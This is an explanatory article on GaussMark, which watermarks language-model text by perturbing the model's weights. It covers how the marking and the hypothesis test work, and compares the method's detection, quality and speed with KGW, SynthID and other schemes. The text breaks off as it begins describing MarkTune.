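# GaussMark: watermarking language models by perturbing their weights

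## Text watermarks before GaussMark

GaussMark is a method for watermarking a language model's text. The provider adds a small amount of secret random noise to some of the model's weights and can later test whether a text is statistically linked to that noise. Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari (2025) introduced the method in a paper they posted in January and presented in July at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

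A text watermark is a hidden statistical signal in generated text that the holder of a secret key can test for. Machine-written text can also be traced in other ways. A provider could store everything its model writes and search the archive, but this raises privacy problems. Another option is to train a classifier to tell human from machine prose. Such classifiers do badly on unfamiliar kinds of text and may flag non-native speakers more often, as Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) note in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. They also have fewer differences to detect as models come to write more like people. A watermark avoids this last problem because the provider deliberately adds a difference to detect.

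### How a model picks the next word

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Vocabularies typically run to 50,000 tokens or more. At each step the model takes the text so far and passes it through many layers of arithmetic, whose adjustable constants are the model's weights. Out comes one number for every token in the vocabulary, the token's logit. The softmax function turns the logits l into probabilities p:

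p_k = exp(l_k) / Σ_i exp(l_i)

Software outside the network then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again.

A provider can watermark text by changing the random draw that selects each token, the logits just before that draw, or the model's weights. Nearly all schemes before GaussMark left the weights unchanged and acted while each token was being chosen, so they are called token-level schemes.

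Whichever point the provider picks, the model needs some freedom in choosing its words. After "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy", almost any writer will put "dog", so that word can't carry a signal. This freedom is called entropy. Code, quotations and short factual answers have little of it, so every scheme described here works worse on them.

### Detection as a hypothesis test

Block and colleagues, like several groups before them, treat detection as a classical hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the text, whoever wrote it, is independent of the key. The alternative is that the marked model produced the text using this key. The detector computes a score for how well the text and key match, then converts it into a p-value, the probability of a score at least this high if the null hypothesis is true. If the p-value falls below a chosen threshold, the detector classifies the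 text as watermarked.

The false positive rate is the share of unmarked texts that the test wrongly flags as watermarked, and the threshold controls it. Power, or the true positive rate, is the share of watermarked texts that the test detects. A stricter threshold lowers both rates.

The null hypothesis is that the text is independent of the key. It assumes nothing about how the text was written, because the randomness that the p-value measures lies in the key. If the null hypothesis were instead that the unmarked model wrote the text, a person with an unusual style could have their text flagged as watermarked merely because they don't write like the model. *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea directly. Its detector draws, say, 999 fresh random keys and counts how many match the text at least as well as the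 real one. If none do, the p-value is 1 in 1,000.

False positives matter in practice because they can lead to false accusations. Block and colleagues cite students whom teachers accused of cheating because of unreliable detectors, and a lawsuit that parents brought in Massachusetts after a school accused their child of cheating with ChatGPT. A school that runs 1,000 honest essays through a test with a 5 percent false positive rate should expect to accuse about 50 innocent students. At a rate of 3 in 100,000, it should expect about one false accusation in 33,000 honest essays. A provider can promise the lower rate only if the test's p-values are valid.

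### Green lists: the scheme of Kirchenbauer and colleagues

The usual point of comparison for GaussMark is the scheme that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) proposed in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, commonly abbreviated KGW. It changes the logits. For each new token the software does the following:

1. It feeds the preceding token (or several preceding tokens) into a hash function, which scrambles its input into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input.
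2. It uses that number as the seed for a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a "green" list holding a fraction γ of the tokens and a "red" list holding the rest.
3. It adds a constant bias δ to the logit of every green token.
4. It applies softmax to the altered logits and draws the token as usual.

Adding δ to a logit multiplies the token's weight in the draw by exp(δ), which is about 2.7 for δ = 1 and 7.4 for δ = 2. (Comparisons with GaussMark use both settings, KGW-1 and KGW-2.) The effect on the text depends on entropy. If γ = 0.25 and the model finds all tokens equally likely, the share of green tokens rises from 25 percent to about 48 percent with δ = 1 and about 71 percent with δ = 2. If the model instead gives one red token a probability of 99 percent and all other tokens are green, the red token keeps a probability of about 93 percent even with δ = 2. So the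 bias mainly affects the choice of token where the model had several good options. Kirchenbauer and colleagues designed it this way after considering a harder rule that banned red tokens, under which a model that had just written "Barack" might be unable to write "Obama".

Detection requires the hash function and the key but not the model. The detector goes through the text, rebuilds the green list at each position, and counts the green tokens. If the text has T tokens and G of them are green, the test statistic is

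z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

which is the excess of green tokens over the expected number, measured in standard deviations. With γ = 0.25 and a text of 200 tokens, an unmarked text should contain 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 6.12. A text with 80 green tokens has z = 30 / 6.12 = 4.9, and chance alone would produce such an excess about once in two million texts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of z = 4, for a nominal false positive rate of 3 in 100,000. In their own trial with OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, with γ = 0.5, δ = 2 and 200 tokens per text, they caught 98.4 percent of the marked texts at that threshold. The misses were mostly low-entropy passages, typically ones where the model was reciting something from its training data.

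The actual false positive rate may be higher than this nominal rate. The formula treats each token as an independent coin toss, but the green lists are fixed once the key is fixed. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human article that mentions Barack Obama thirty times collects thirty green tokens from a single toss. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore recommend counting each repeated sequence only once. The z-test also approximates the distribution of the green token count with a bell curve, which can add error. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), which proposes a rival scheme, reports measured false positive rates for the z-test consistently above the theoretical ones.

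Seeding the lists with more preceding tokens makes repeats rarer but the watermark easier to damage. A token's colour depends on every token used in its seed, so changing one word can spoil the evidence from several words after it.

### Steering the randomness instead

KGW alters the model's probabilities. Another family of schemes keeps the probabilities and replaces the random numbers used to sample from them. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3. Ordinary software picks a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "yes" if it is at most 0.7. A watermarking provider can take that number from a secret, random-looking sequence instead. Readers without the key still see "yes" seven times in ten on average. Someone with the key can check whether low numbers in the sequence tend to go with "yes" and high ones with "no". Such a scheme is called distortion-free because,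 averaged over keys, it leaves the model's output distribution unchanged. Kuditipudi and colleagues prove that if a model's output is nearly deterministic, no distortion-free watermark on it can be reliably detected.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then on leave at OpenAI, described the approach in November 2022 in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. His version uses the Gumbel-max trick. *Mark My Words* (2023) gives the formula. The software computes a pseudorandom number r_i between 0 and 1 for every token i from the key and the recent text, then writes the token with the largest value of log(r_i) / p_i, where p_i is the model's probability for that token. Each token is still chosen with probability exactly p_i, but the chosen tokens have unusually high values of r_i, which the key holder can add up to detect the watermark.

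In Aaronson's scheme, the same recent text always yields the same r_i, so the model can start repeating itself over a long answer. Kuditipudi and colleagues noticed this on prompts such as requests for a list of 20 movies, and therefore do not count the scheme as distortion-free. *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (2026) calls it distortion-free for a single step, a narrower claim that is compatible with theirs. Kuditipudi and colleagues' own scheme does not use a hash. The provider and detector share one long list of random numbers, and each answer starts at a random place in it. The detector looks for the best alignment between the text and the list, allowing for inserted and deleted words, so the scheme tolerates heavy editing. But to avoid reusing parts of the list, the provider has to lengthen it as the number of answers grows, which slows the search in proportion.

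SynthID-Text, from Google DeepMind, chooses each token by a tournament. In the simplest form Dathathri and colleagues describe, it draws 2^m candidates from the model's distribution, allowing repeats, and pairs them off. The candidate with the higher keyed pseudorandom score in each pair advances, and the one left after m rounds becomes the next token. With two competitors per match, the average distribution of a single token is unchanged, and further precautions extend this to whole texts. Google uses the scheme in its Gemini chatbot, after a live trial on nearly 20 million responses. OpenAI never deployed Aaronson's scheme, partly because it feared customers would dislike it and leave, according to Aaronson's late 2025 talk *Theory and AI Alignment*.

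### Two complaints, and a third problem

One of Block and colleagues' two main objections to token-level schemes is the engineering work they require. Providers generate text with heavily optimised software, and a scheme that changes the logits or the sampling of tokens has to be built into that software, then rebuilt when faster software replaces it. SynthID-Text partly supports this objection. Production systems often use speculative sampling, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. Dathathri and colleagues had to devise two ways of combining their watermark with it, one of which may lose some speed and the other some detectability. Google evidently made this work, but a watermark in the weights needs no such integration, because unmodified software will produce marked text.

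Block and colleagues also object that token-level schemes treat text as a string of tokens with no structure. The key favours tokens without regard to meaning or phrasing, so a paraphrase that preserves every idea can still erase the watermark. Aaronson concedes that a student could defeat his own method by asking for an essay in French and running it through Google Translate. Block and colleagues reason that a model's weights encode much of the structure of language. At this stage of the argument, they only hope that a mark placed there, which they call a "structural" watermark, will survive rewording better. In exchange, they give up distortion-freeness, arguing that readers cannot perceive small shifts in a model's distribution and that a provider does not need the distribution to stay exactly the same.

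Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, and whoever runs it controls the sampling software. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* that this person can remove every token-level watermark, with no loss of quality, by sampling from the original probabilities. In this setting, a watermark can reach the text only if it is in the weights.

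### The nearest forerunner

Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, had put one there the year before. (The full list of authors is Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn, Tal Malkin and Mariana Raykova.) Their scheme works on the last layer of the network, where the logit of token i is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs plus a constant, the bias:

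l_i = w_i,0 + Σ_j w_i,j v_j

The scheme adds a random number to each bias w_i,0, drawn from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation ε. The list of these numbers is the key. The change makes some tokens slightly more likely and others slightly less likely in every context. This resembles KGW with a single fixed green list, except that each token's bias changes by a different amount. The detector adds up the key's numbers for the distinct tokens in a text. The sum should be near zero for an unrelated text and grow with length for a marked one. Detection requires neither the model nor the prompt.

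In tests on OPT-1.3B with responses of around 300 tokens, this detector detected at least 80 percent of the marked texts once ε reached 0.5. A simpler detector that only counted tokens with a positive number, much like counting green tokens, did significantly worse. Christ and colleagues also prove that an attacker who changes only the last-layer biases, and knows little about their original values, cannot remove the mark without damaging the model.

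The scheme needs a last-layer bias. According to Gloaguen and colleagues, no prominent open-weight architecture has one; the final step is a matrix multiplication with no added constant to perturb. A provider could add a bias, but the key would then sit in a separate, visible component that anyone who downloads the model can disable.

GaussMark still uses Gaussian noise but doesn't depend on the bias. The provider can add the noise to any weights the model already has, such as one matrix in a middle layer, without changing the architecture. The detector is no longer simple, however, because a weight deep inside the network affects many tokens at once, in ways that depend on the context, whereas a last-layer bias raises or lowers one known token's score by a known amount. The detector therefore has to run the model to find out how the noise should have shifted a particular text.

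## How GaussMark marks and tests a text

GaussMark has two procedures. The provider runs the first once, before deploying the model, and the second whenever someone wants to know where a text came from.

### Adding the noise

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. The feed-forward part includes an "up-projection", a large matrix that expands the list of numbers representing a token, and a "down-projection" that shrinks it again. To mark a model, the provider does the following:

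1. It picks one feed-forward matrix in one layer. Call the number of weights in it d.
2. It draws d independent random numbers from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance σ². Together they form the noise vector ξ, written ξ ~ N(0, σ²I).
3. It stores ξ as the secret key, along with a copy of the clean weights.
4. It adds each number in ξ to the corresponding weight and leaves the rest of the model alone.

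The provider then generates text from the altered model with standard sampling software. The noise is the same for every answer, so all the model's texts are linked to the same key.

### Computing the score

The noise makes some texts slightly more likely than under the clean model and others slightly less likely. The detector checks whether the text is one that this particular noise made more likely.

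It first runs the clean model over the text and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens actually there. This sum is the text's log-likelihood. Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, then computes how fast the log-likelihood would rise if each of the d weights rose a little. These d slopes make up the log-likelihood gradient, g. A large positive entry in g means that raising that weight would make the text more likely. If the marked model wrote the text, the entries of g should tend to agree in sign with those of ξ. The test statistic measures this agreement:

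ψ = ⟨ξ, g⟩ / (σ‖g‖)

Here ⟨ξ, g⟩ is the inner product of ξ and g (the sum of their entrywise products), and ‖g‖ is the length of g. The detector flags the text if ψ is at least Φ⁻¹(1−α), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A standard normal variable exceeds this threshold with probability α. The threshold is 2.33 for a false positive rate of 1 percent and 3.72 for 1 in 10,000. The p-value is 1 − Φ(ψ).

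Suppose the matrix had only three weights, with ξ/σ = (1.2, −0.5, 0.8) and g = (3, −1, 2). Their inner product is 3.6 + 0.5 + 1.6 = 5.7, and the length of g is √(9 + 1 + 4) = 3.74. So ψ = 5.7 / 3.74 = 1.52 and p = 0.064, which would not count as a detection even at the 5 percent level.

Yet the two vectors in this example point in almost exactly the same direction. Three random numbers can easily line up with something by accident. The score ψ equals the length of ξ/σ, which is about √d, times the cosine of the angle between ξ and g. With three weights, even perfect alignment gives a score of only about 1.5 for this key. With 58 million weights, √d is about 7,600, so a cosine of 0.0005 is enough for a score near 4. GaussMark relies on this large number of dimensions to detect a very small alignment.

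### What the detector must hold

The detector needs the text, the key and the clean weights. It runs one forward pass through the model and a partial backward pass. Backpropagation starts at the output, so if the marked matrix is near the end of the network, the backward pass can stop after a few layers.

This is more than KGW requires, since KGW's detector doesn't need the model. *MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025), a follow-up that trains a GaussMark model further to strengthen its signal, reports a peak of about 108 GiB of GPU memory when testing 64 passages of 200 tokens at once with a 4-billion-parameter model. That fits on one large data-centre GPU, but a school could not easily run its own detector. The provider must also keep the clean weights private if it releases the marked model, because anyone with both versions could recover the key by subtracting one from the other.

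In theory, g should be the gradient of the text's probability given the prompt, but a detector rarely has the prompt. It can instead compute the gradient of the text's probability without the prompt. The p-value remains valid, and the only risk is a weaker signal. Block and colleagues compared detection with and without the prompt and concluded that GaussMark doesn't need it. Zhao and colleagues ran all their detection tests without it.

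### Where the formula comes from

Imagine that only two authors were possible, the clean model and the marked model. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, identifies the best test for such a choice. At any given false positive rate, the most powerful score is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the text under one author divided by its probability under the other. Writing θ for the clean weights and y for the text, the logarithm of that ratio is

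log p_{θ+ξ}(y) − log p_θ(y) ≈ ⟨ξ, g⟩

The right-hand side is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion. For a small step in the weights, the change in log-likelihood is roughly the slope times the step, summed over all the weights. Block and colleagues keep only this term.

For a text unrelated to the key, the approximation ⟨ξ, g⟩ follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ‖g‖, whoever wrote the text. This is an advantage over the exact ratio, which has no such simple distribution. But σ‖g‖ differs from text to text, so a fixed threshold on ⟨ξ, g⟩ would flag texts with large gradients more often. Dividing ⟨ξ, g⟩ by σ‖g‖ removes this difference.

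This normalisation loses some statistical power. A long gradient means that the text's probability was sensitive to the noise, so the text can carry more evidence, but dividing by the gradient's length discards that information. In Block and colleagues' analysis of a simplified model, the loss of power depends on R/r, the ratio between upper and lower limits on the gradient's length. If most texts have gradients of similar length, the loss is small.

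### Why the p-values are exact

The proof that the false positive rate equals α is short:

1. Take any text that is independent of the key. The clean model determines its gradient g, and ξ plays no part in that calculation. So g is a fixed vector as far as the key is concerned.
2. Divide g by its length to get a vector u of length 1. The score ψ is then the component of ξ/σ along u.
3. The entries of ξ/σ are independent standard normal variables. Their joint distribution looks the same in every direction, so the component along any fixed direction is itself standard normal. (Algebraically, Σ u_i ξ_i/σ is a sum of independent normal variables with total variance Σ u_i² = 1.)
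4. This holds for every text, so it also holds for any mixture of texts. The chance that ψ reaches Φ⁻¹(1−α) is exactly α.

The proof's only technical condition is that g is finite and nonzero. The model doesn't have to predict human prose well, and the proof doesn't use the Taylor approximation, which affects only power. KGW's z-test, by comparison, is only approximate. The gradient must be computed with the clean weights, because a gradient computed on the marked model would depend on ξ, and step 1 would fail.

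### Two limits of the guarantee

The probability α is an average over draws of the key, but a provider draws one key and may apply it to millions of texts. For two texts unrelated to the key, the correlation between their scores equals the cosine of the angle between their gradients. Texts on the same subject or in the same style may well have similar gradients, so an unlucky key could raise the scores of a whole genre towards the threshold.

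Suppose, for example, that the gradients of any two lab reports have a cosine of 0.2, and the provider sets α at 1 percent. The false positive rate on lab reports would still average 1 percent across keys, but it would be 5.5 percent or higher for about 2 percent of keys and well under 1 percent for many others. Before relying on a key, a provider could check its false positive rate on a large archive of human writing in each genre.

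The guarantee also covers only texts that are independent of the key, such as anything written before the provider drew it. A student's rewrite of a marked draft isn't independent, even if the student changed every sentence, because the draft depended on the key. The proof therefore puts no limit on how often the test will flag such rewrites. It also doesn't cover a text that someone has adjusted by querying the detector repeatedly until it was flagged. A tiny p-value is evidence of some link between the text and the key, but it doesn't show how much of the text the model wrote.

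Zhao and colleagues generated 500 passages of 200 tokens each with a marked version of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. GaussMark detected 48 percent of them with its threshold set for a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000. Zhao and colleagues took that threshold from the theory and did not check the rate by counting false positives on human text. Such a check would take a much larger sample, since 500 unmarked texts would produce only 0.05 false positives on average at that rate.

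In the other check, they drew ten new keys and used them to test text that a model had written under a different key. That model had also gone through MarkTune's extra training, which doesn't affect the proof. At a nominal rate of 1 percent, each new key flagged between 0.8 and 1.4 percent of 500 texts. The total was 59 false positives where 50 were expected, an excess well within chance. Strong correlation between texts would have given some keys much higher false positive rates than others, but none of the ten stood out. The implementation therefore seems to match the mathematics, at least on this material. However, ten keys are too few to find a problem that affects one key in fifty, and a model's continuations of news articles are less varied than human writing.

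The same experiment matters for a provider that gives each customer a separately marked copy of a model. Independent keys this long are almost at right angles to one another, so text from one copy should rarely match another copy's key. But the risk of a false match grows with the number of keys tried on a text. With 100 keys and a threshold of 1 in 10,000 for each, the chance of at least one false match could be as high as 1 percent.

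### How strong the signal gets

A valid test could still be useless if marked texts scored no higher than unmarked ones. A toy model shows why they do score higher. Let the "language model" output a list of d numbers instead of a text, each equal to the corresponding weight plus independent Gaussian noise z with variance 1. The gradient of the log-likelihood is then the output minus the clean weights. For a marked output this is ξ + z, so

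ψ = ⟨ξ, ξ + z⟩ / (σ‖ξ + z‖)

When d is large, ⟨ξ, ξ⟩ is close to σ²d, the cross term ⟨ξ, z⟩ is comparatively small, and ‖ξ + z‖ is close to √((1 + σ²)d). Putting these together gives

ψ ≈ σ√d / √(1 + σ²)

With d = 1,000,000 and σ = 0.005, a marked output scores about 5, give or take 1. An unmarked output scores 0, give or take 1, and would reach 5 about once in 3.5 million tries. Yet the watermark typically shifts each number by only a two-hundredth of its random variation, too little to see in any single number. Zhao and colleagues prove a precise version of this result. The corresponding lemma in the original GaussMark paper omits a factor of σ.

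Block and colleagues analyse a linear softmax model, which is equivalent to a language model with every layer frozen except the last. They find that the test's power rises with the number of dimensions the noise occupies, the length of the text and its entropy. The reason, by a rough calculation, is that for small σ the expected score of a marked text is about σ times the typical length of g, which is √d in the toy model.

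Each token adds one term to g. In text the model itself writes, these terms are uncorrelated, so the length of g grows roughly with the square root of the number of tokens, and four times as much text gives about twice the score. A token the model was certain to write adds almost nothing, because no small change to the weights could make it more likely.

Raising σ improves detection only up to a point, and Block and colleagues found that too much noise weakens it. The gradient gives the slope at the clean weights, so if the noise moves the model far from them, the gradient no longer predicts which texts have become more likely.

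Zhao and colleagues also prove a bound for more general models. Under their assumptions, missed detections decline exponentially as d increases. But the theorem requires the log-likelihood of every text to be strongly concave in the weights, meaning that it curves downward everywhere by at least a fixed amount. They acknowledge that nobody has established this for the models they test. No model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum text length can satisfy it, because the probability of every text would have to shrink to zero as the weights grew without limit, while all the probabilities still summed to 1. The theorem is best treated as an idealised description of how σ and d interact, and evidence for GaussMark's power on real models has to come from experiments.

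Stronger noise also changes the model more. Kullback–Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, and Zhao and colleagues show that its average between the marked and clean models is at most a constant times σ²d. In the toy model, the average is exactly σ²d/2, which for small σ is half the square of the expected score. Doubling the expected score therefore quadruples the divergence, though this doesn't show whether readers would notice the change.

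### Choosing the matrix and the amount of noise

The theory doesn't specify which matrix to perturb, so providers have to choose one by trial. Earlier experiments, in which small changes to a model's weights preserved or even improved its quality, encouraged Block and colleagues. For Meta's Llama3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, they chose the up-projection matrix in layer 28. It has about 58 million weights, less than 1 percent of the model. They chose settings for Mistral-7B and Phi3.5-Mini in the same way.

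The GaussMark paper's table lists the noise for Llama3.1-8B as 3 × 10⁻⁴ under the heading "Variance (σ²)", although its prose sometimes uses "variance" for σ itself. If the number is the variance, σ is about 0.017, nearly 60 times larger than if the number is σ. The heading looks right, because a σ of 0.017 would make the noise about as large as the weights, which are typically around 0.01 to 0.02 in size in matrices like this one. Zhao and colleagues needed similar relative noise when they tuned GaussMark for two other models. They set σ to 1.0 times the root-mean-square size of the weights in the matrix for Qwen3-4B-Base and 1.2 times for Llama2-7B.

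The noise is small relative to the whole model, but it is as large as the original weights in the one matrix it changes. The model still works because the other layers are unchanged and because random changes to millions of weights largely cancel out in the matrix's output, whereas the effects of the trained weights add up.

To choose which matrix to perturb, Zhao and colleagues ran GaussMark on 500 prompts for each candidate. The search took about an hour per model on a single GPU. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the up-projections in layers 26, 28 and 30 had similar detection rates, from 79 to 82 percent at a 1 percent false positive rate. The down-projection in layer 28 had a detection rate of only 61 percent and raised perplexity (a measure of how surprising a text is to a reference model) more than the up-projection in the same layer did. A provider probably doesn't need to find exactly the right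 layer, but the kind of matrix seems to matter.

The amount of noise is harder to choose. When Zhao and colleagues raised σ from 1.0 to 1.6 on the same model, detection rose from 79 to 97 percent, but perplexity also rose from 5.16 to 5.79, compared with 4.92 for the unmarked model. More noise was still improving detection at these settings, so text quality set the practical limit.

### Keeping the noise out of the important directions

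Block and colleagues also propose a rank-reduced variant, which aims to strengthen the watermark signal without doing more damage to the model. A weight matrix acts strongly on inputs in some directions and weakly on inputs in others. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique of linear algebra, ranks these directions by strength. The provider applies it to the chosen matrix, leaves the strongest directions unchanged, and adds Gaussian noise only in the rest.

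The validity proof still holds with one adjustment. The noise is still Gaussian and has the same distribution in every direction it can occupy, so the detector must use only the part of g that lies in those directions and divide by that part's length. Power could rise or fall. Excluding the influential directions loses any signal they would have carried, but it may let the provider use a larger σ in the rest before text quality drops.

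## Detection, text quality and speed compared with token-level schemes

Block and colleagues tested GaussMark on three small open-weight models: Llama3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi3.5-Mini. They had each model continue the first 200 tokens of each of 1,000 news articles from C4, a large collection of web text. They repeated this with three keys per model.

### How much text the test needs

On all three models, the test detected a larger share of watermarked texts as length increased, then levelled off. Phi3.5-Mini was the hardest to mark. Unlike the other two, it had been instruction-tuned, meaning it was further trained to answer requests. Its text has much less entropy as a result, so the noise has fewer word choices to influence. Larger gradient norms were associated with smaller p-values, both across text lengths and across models, as the theory predicts.

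Phi3.5-Mini's gradients also varied more in length, which reduces the test's power. In a sample of 150 responses to five prompts, the longest gradient for a given prompt was up to 40 times as long as the shortest on Phi3.5-Mini, and less than 25 times as long on the other two models.

Block and colleagues acknowledge that GaussMark generally needs more text for a reliable detection than KGW, SynthID-Text or the scheme of Kuditipudi and colleagues.

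### What the noise does to quality

GaussMark changes the model's output distribution, so Block and colleagues measured its effect on quality with three benchmarks. SuperGLUE is a set of eight language-understanding tasks, and GSM-8K contains grade-school maths problems. For AlpacaEval, GPT-4o chose between the marked and the unmarked model's answers to about 800 requests, so a win rate of 0.50 means no difference.

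| Model | SuperGLUE, unmarked | SuperGLUE, marked | GSM-8K, unmarked | GSM-8K, marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.701 | 0.709 | 0.630 | 0.611 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.684 | 0.703 | 0.429 | 0.432 |
| Phi3.5-Mini | 0.645 | 0.649 | 0.842 | 0.855 |

The marked model did slightly better in five of these six comparisons. Random noise probably didn't improve the models, so these gains mostly indicate the size of the measurement error. In the sixth comparison, Llama on GSM-8K, accuracy fell by 1.9 percentage points. That is about one standard error of the difference, so the result is compatible with no loss, but also with a loss of five points.

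SuperGLUE is a less sensitive test. The standard error of the average is around three points, and some of the tasks could hardly show damage. On WiC, a yes-or-no task about word meanings, Llama scored about 50 percent with or without the watermark, no better than guessing.

On AlpacaEval, the marked versions of Mistral and Phi had win rates of 0.50 and 0.49, and Llama's was 0.45. To see how much win rates vary by chance, Block and colleagues also compared each unmarked model with itself, using different random seeds. Llama's win rates in these comparisons ranged from 0.46 to 0.54, so the marked model's was just below that range.

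The marked model's ability to predict human text is a more sensitive measure. On the 1,000 C4 articles, the watermark raised Llama's average cross-entropy (the negative log-probability per token) from 2.171 to 2.233, a 6 percent increase in perplexity. Perplexity rose about 2 percent for Mistral and Phi. Block and colleagues describe these results as essentially no difference, but Llama's cross-entropy increase is about three standard errors. The rank-reduced variant, which keeps the noise out of a matrix's strongest directions, reduced Llama's perplexity increase to about 2 percent.

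These numbers are probably somewhat too favourable to GaussMark, because Block and colleagues used the same tests to choose their settings. They tried many combinations of layer, matrix and noise level, and measured p-values on the same 1,000 prompts. They discarded settings that did significantly worse on SuperGLUE or GSM-8K, tested the rest on AlpacaEval, and kept the most detectable setting that had not hurt performance. This search favours settings that scored well on the benchmarks by chance. Testing on tasks that were not used to choose the settings would give a fairer estimate.

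Zhao and colleagues later tested GaussMark on two other models. It had a negligible effect on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but did substantially worse than MarkTune, their trained version of the method, on GSM-8K and especially on MBPP, a set of programming problems. The researchers suggest that the large perturbation GaussMark needs for a usable signal can harm performance on such tasks.

### The original comparison with KGW

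Block and colleagues compared GaussMark with only one token-level scheme, KGW. They left out SynthID-Text because the tested version relied on a trained classifier without guaranteed p-values, and the scheme of Kuditipudi and colleagues because its detector was too slow. To save computing time, they ran KGW on 100 prompts, a tenth as many as for GaussMark, so the detection rates for KGW are less precise.

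GaussMark detected about as well as KGW-1, with some variation between models and measures. KGW-2 detected better than both. The case for GaussMark therefore depends on what each scheme costs in quality, which Block and colleagues measured with AlpacaEval win rates against the unmarked model:

| Model | GaussMark | GaussMark, rank-reduced | KGW-1 | KGW-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
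| Mistral-7B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Phi3.5-Mini | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

The paper concludes that GaussMark or its rank-reduced version improves on KGW in all cases. The table supports this for KGW-2 but not for KGW-1. On Llama, ordinary GaussMark did worse than KGW-1, and the rank-reduced version only tied with it. On Phi, GaussMark led by one point, but with about 800 questions the standard error of each win rate is nearly two points. GaussMark had a noticeable lead only on Mistral. Picking the better of two GaussMark variants for each model also gives GaussMark two chances to beat a single KGW result.

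### The speed claim

GaussMark adds nothing to generation time, whereas KGW requires extra computation at every token. However, most of the "orders of magnitude" speed gap that Block and colleagues report comes from the software they used. They generated GaussMark's text with vLLM, a package built for speed, and KGW's with Hugging Face's slower standard open-source code.

The paper acknowledges that this comparison may look unfair, but defends it by repeating the engineering argument that GaussMark works with any fast generation software as it stands. That is little evidence of how slow KGW would be if someone built it into the same software.

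Zhao and colleagues compared the schemes more evenly by running them all through the same Hugging Face code on one H200, a data-centre GPU, and generating 200 tokens for one prompt at a time. With Qwen3-4B-Base, an answer took 3.37 seconds with GaussMark, 3.71 with KGW and 3.97 with SynthID. With Llama2-7B, the times were 2.42, 2.65 and 2.88 seconds. Across both models, GaussMark took between 5 and 16 percent less time than the token-level schemes, which also included Aaronson's Gumbel-max method. These savings are worthwhile for a company that serves millions of users, but they are far smaller than orders of magnitude.

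Detection was fast for every scheme. GaussMark took 26 milliseconds per text on Qwen3-4B-Base, compared with 70 for KGW and 36 for SynthID. The KGW time depends on a research toolkit's implementation, and the GaussMark time depends on having a powerful GPU with the clean model already loaded.

### A wider comparison at 200 tokens

The same paper compares detection and quality across more schemes. Zhao and colleagues gave each model 500 C4 prompts and generated 200 tokens per prompt. They measured perplexity with a larger model from the same family. The detection columns show the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1 percent.

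| Scheme | Qwen3-4B-Base, detected | Qwen3-4B-Base, perplexity | Llama2-7B, detected | Llama2-7B, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 1.0% | 4.92 | 1.0% | 6.55 |
| GaussMark | 78.8% | 5.16 | 71.2% | 6.78 |
| KGW-1 | 96.4% | 5.51 | 88.6% | 7.09 |
| KGW-2 | 99.8% | 6.65 | 99.6% | 8.14 |
| Gumbel-max | 98.0% | 4.89 | 98.8% | 6.56 |
| SynthID | 98.6% | 5.05 | 99.4% | 6.73 |
| KGW distilled into the weights | 76.2% | 5.54 | 58.2% | 7.04 |
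| MarkTune | 96.4% | 5.04 | 98.2% | 6.75 |

GaussMark missed about a fifth of the watermarked texts on Qwen and more than a quarter on Llama2. KGW-1 missed far fewer but raised perplexity more. On ELI5, a set of questions that call for long answers, GaussMark detected 73.4 percent of watermarked texts on Qwen, with lower perplexity than KGW-1, which detected 71.0 percent. On Llama2, GaussMark detected 62.2 percent and KGW-1 detected 94.6 percent.

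A provider that cares about quality could, however, use a lower bias than KGW-1. In a separate test on Qwen, Zhao and colleagues tried KGW with a bias of 0.8. It detected 86.1 percent of texts at a perplexity of 5.14, while GaussMark detected 78.8 percent at 5.16. So KGW detected more at nearly equal perplexity, at least on this model and this kind of text.

SynthID, a stronger competitor, detected nearly all watermarked text and had lower perplexity than GaussMark on both models. Gumbel-max had the lowest perplexity of any watermark, but its text was repetitive. On Qwen, 18 percent of its three-token sequences were duplicates within the same text, compared with 4 percent for the unmarked model. On these results, a provider that controls its own sampling software would have little reason to choose GaussMark.

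GaussMark did much better against other watermarks embedded in the weights. It had better detection and lower perplexity than the distilled version of KGW, in which a model learns to imitate KGW's altered probabilities. Zhao and colleagues also tested the scheme of Christ and colleagues, after adding the last-layer bias that Qwen lacks. That scheme detected 31 percent of texts at a perplexity of 5.25 and 88 percent at 5.60.

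Block is an author of both the GaussMark and MarkTune papers, so this isn't an outside evaluation of GaussMark. It isn't neutral either, because researchers proposing an improvement have little incentive to get the most out of the older method. Zhao and colleagues did, however, search for a good matrix for GaussMark on each model.

### Training the watermark in

GaussMark's noise is random, so much of it may damage the text without helping detection. MarkTune starts from a GaussMark model and uses reinforcement learning to find more useful changes to the weights. On Qwen it works as follows:

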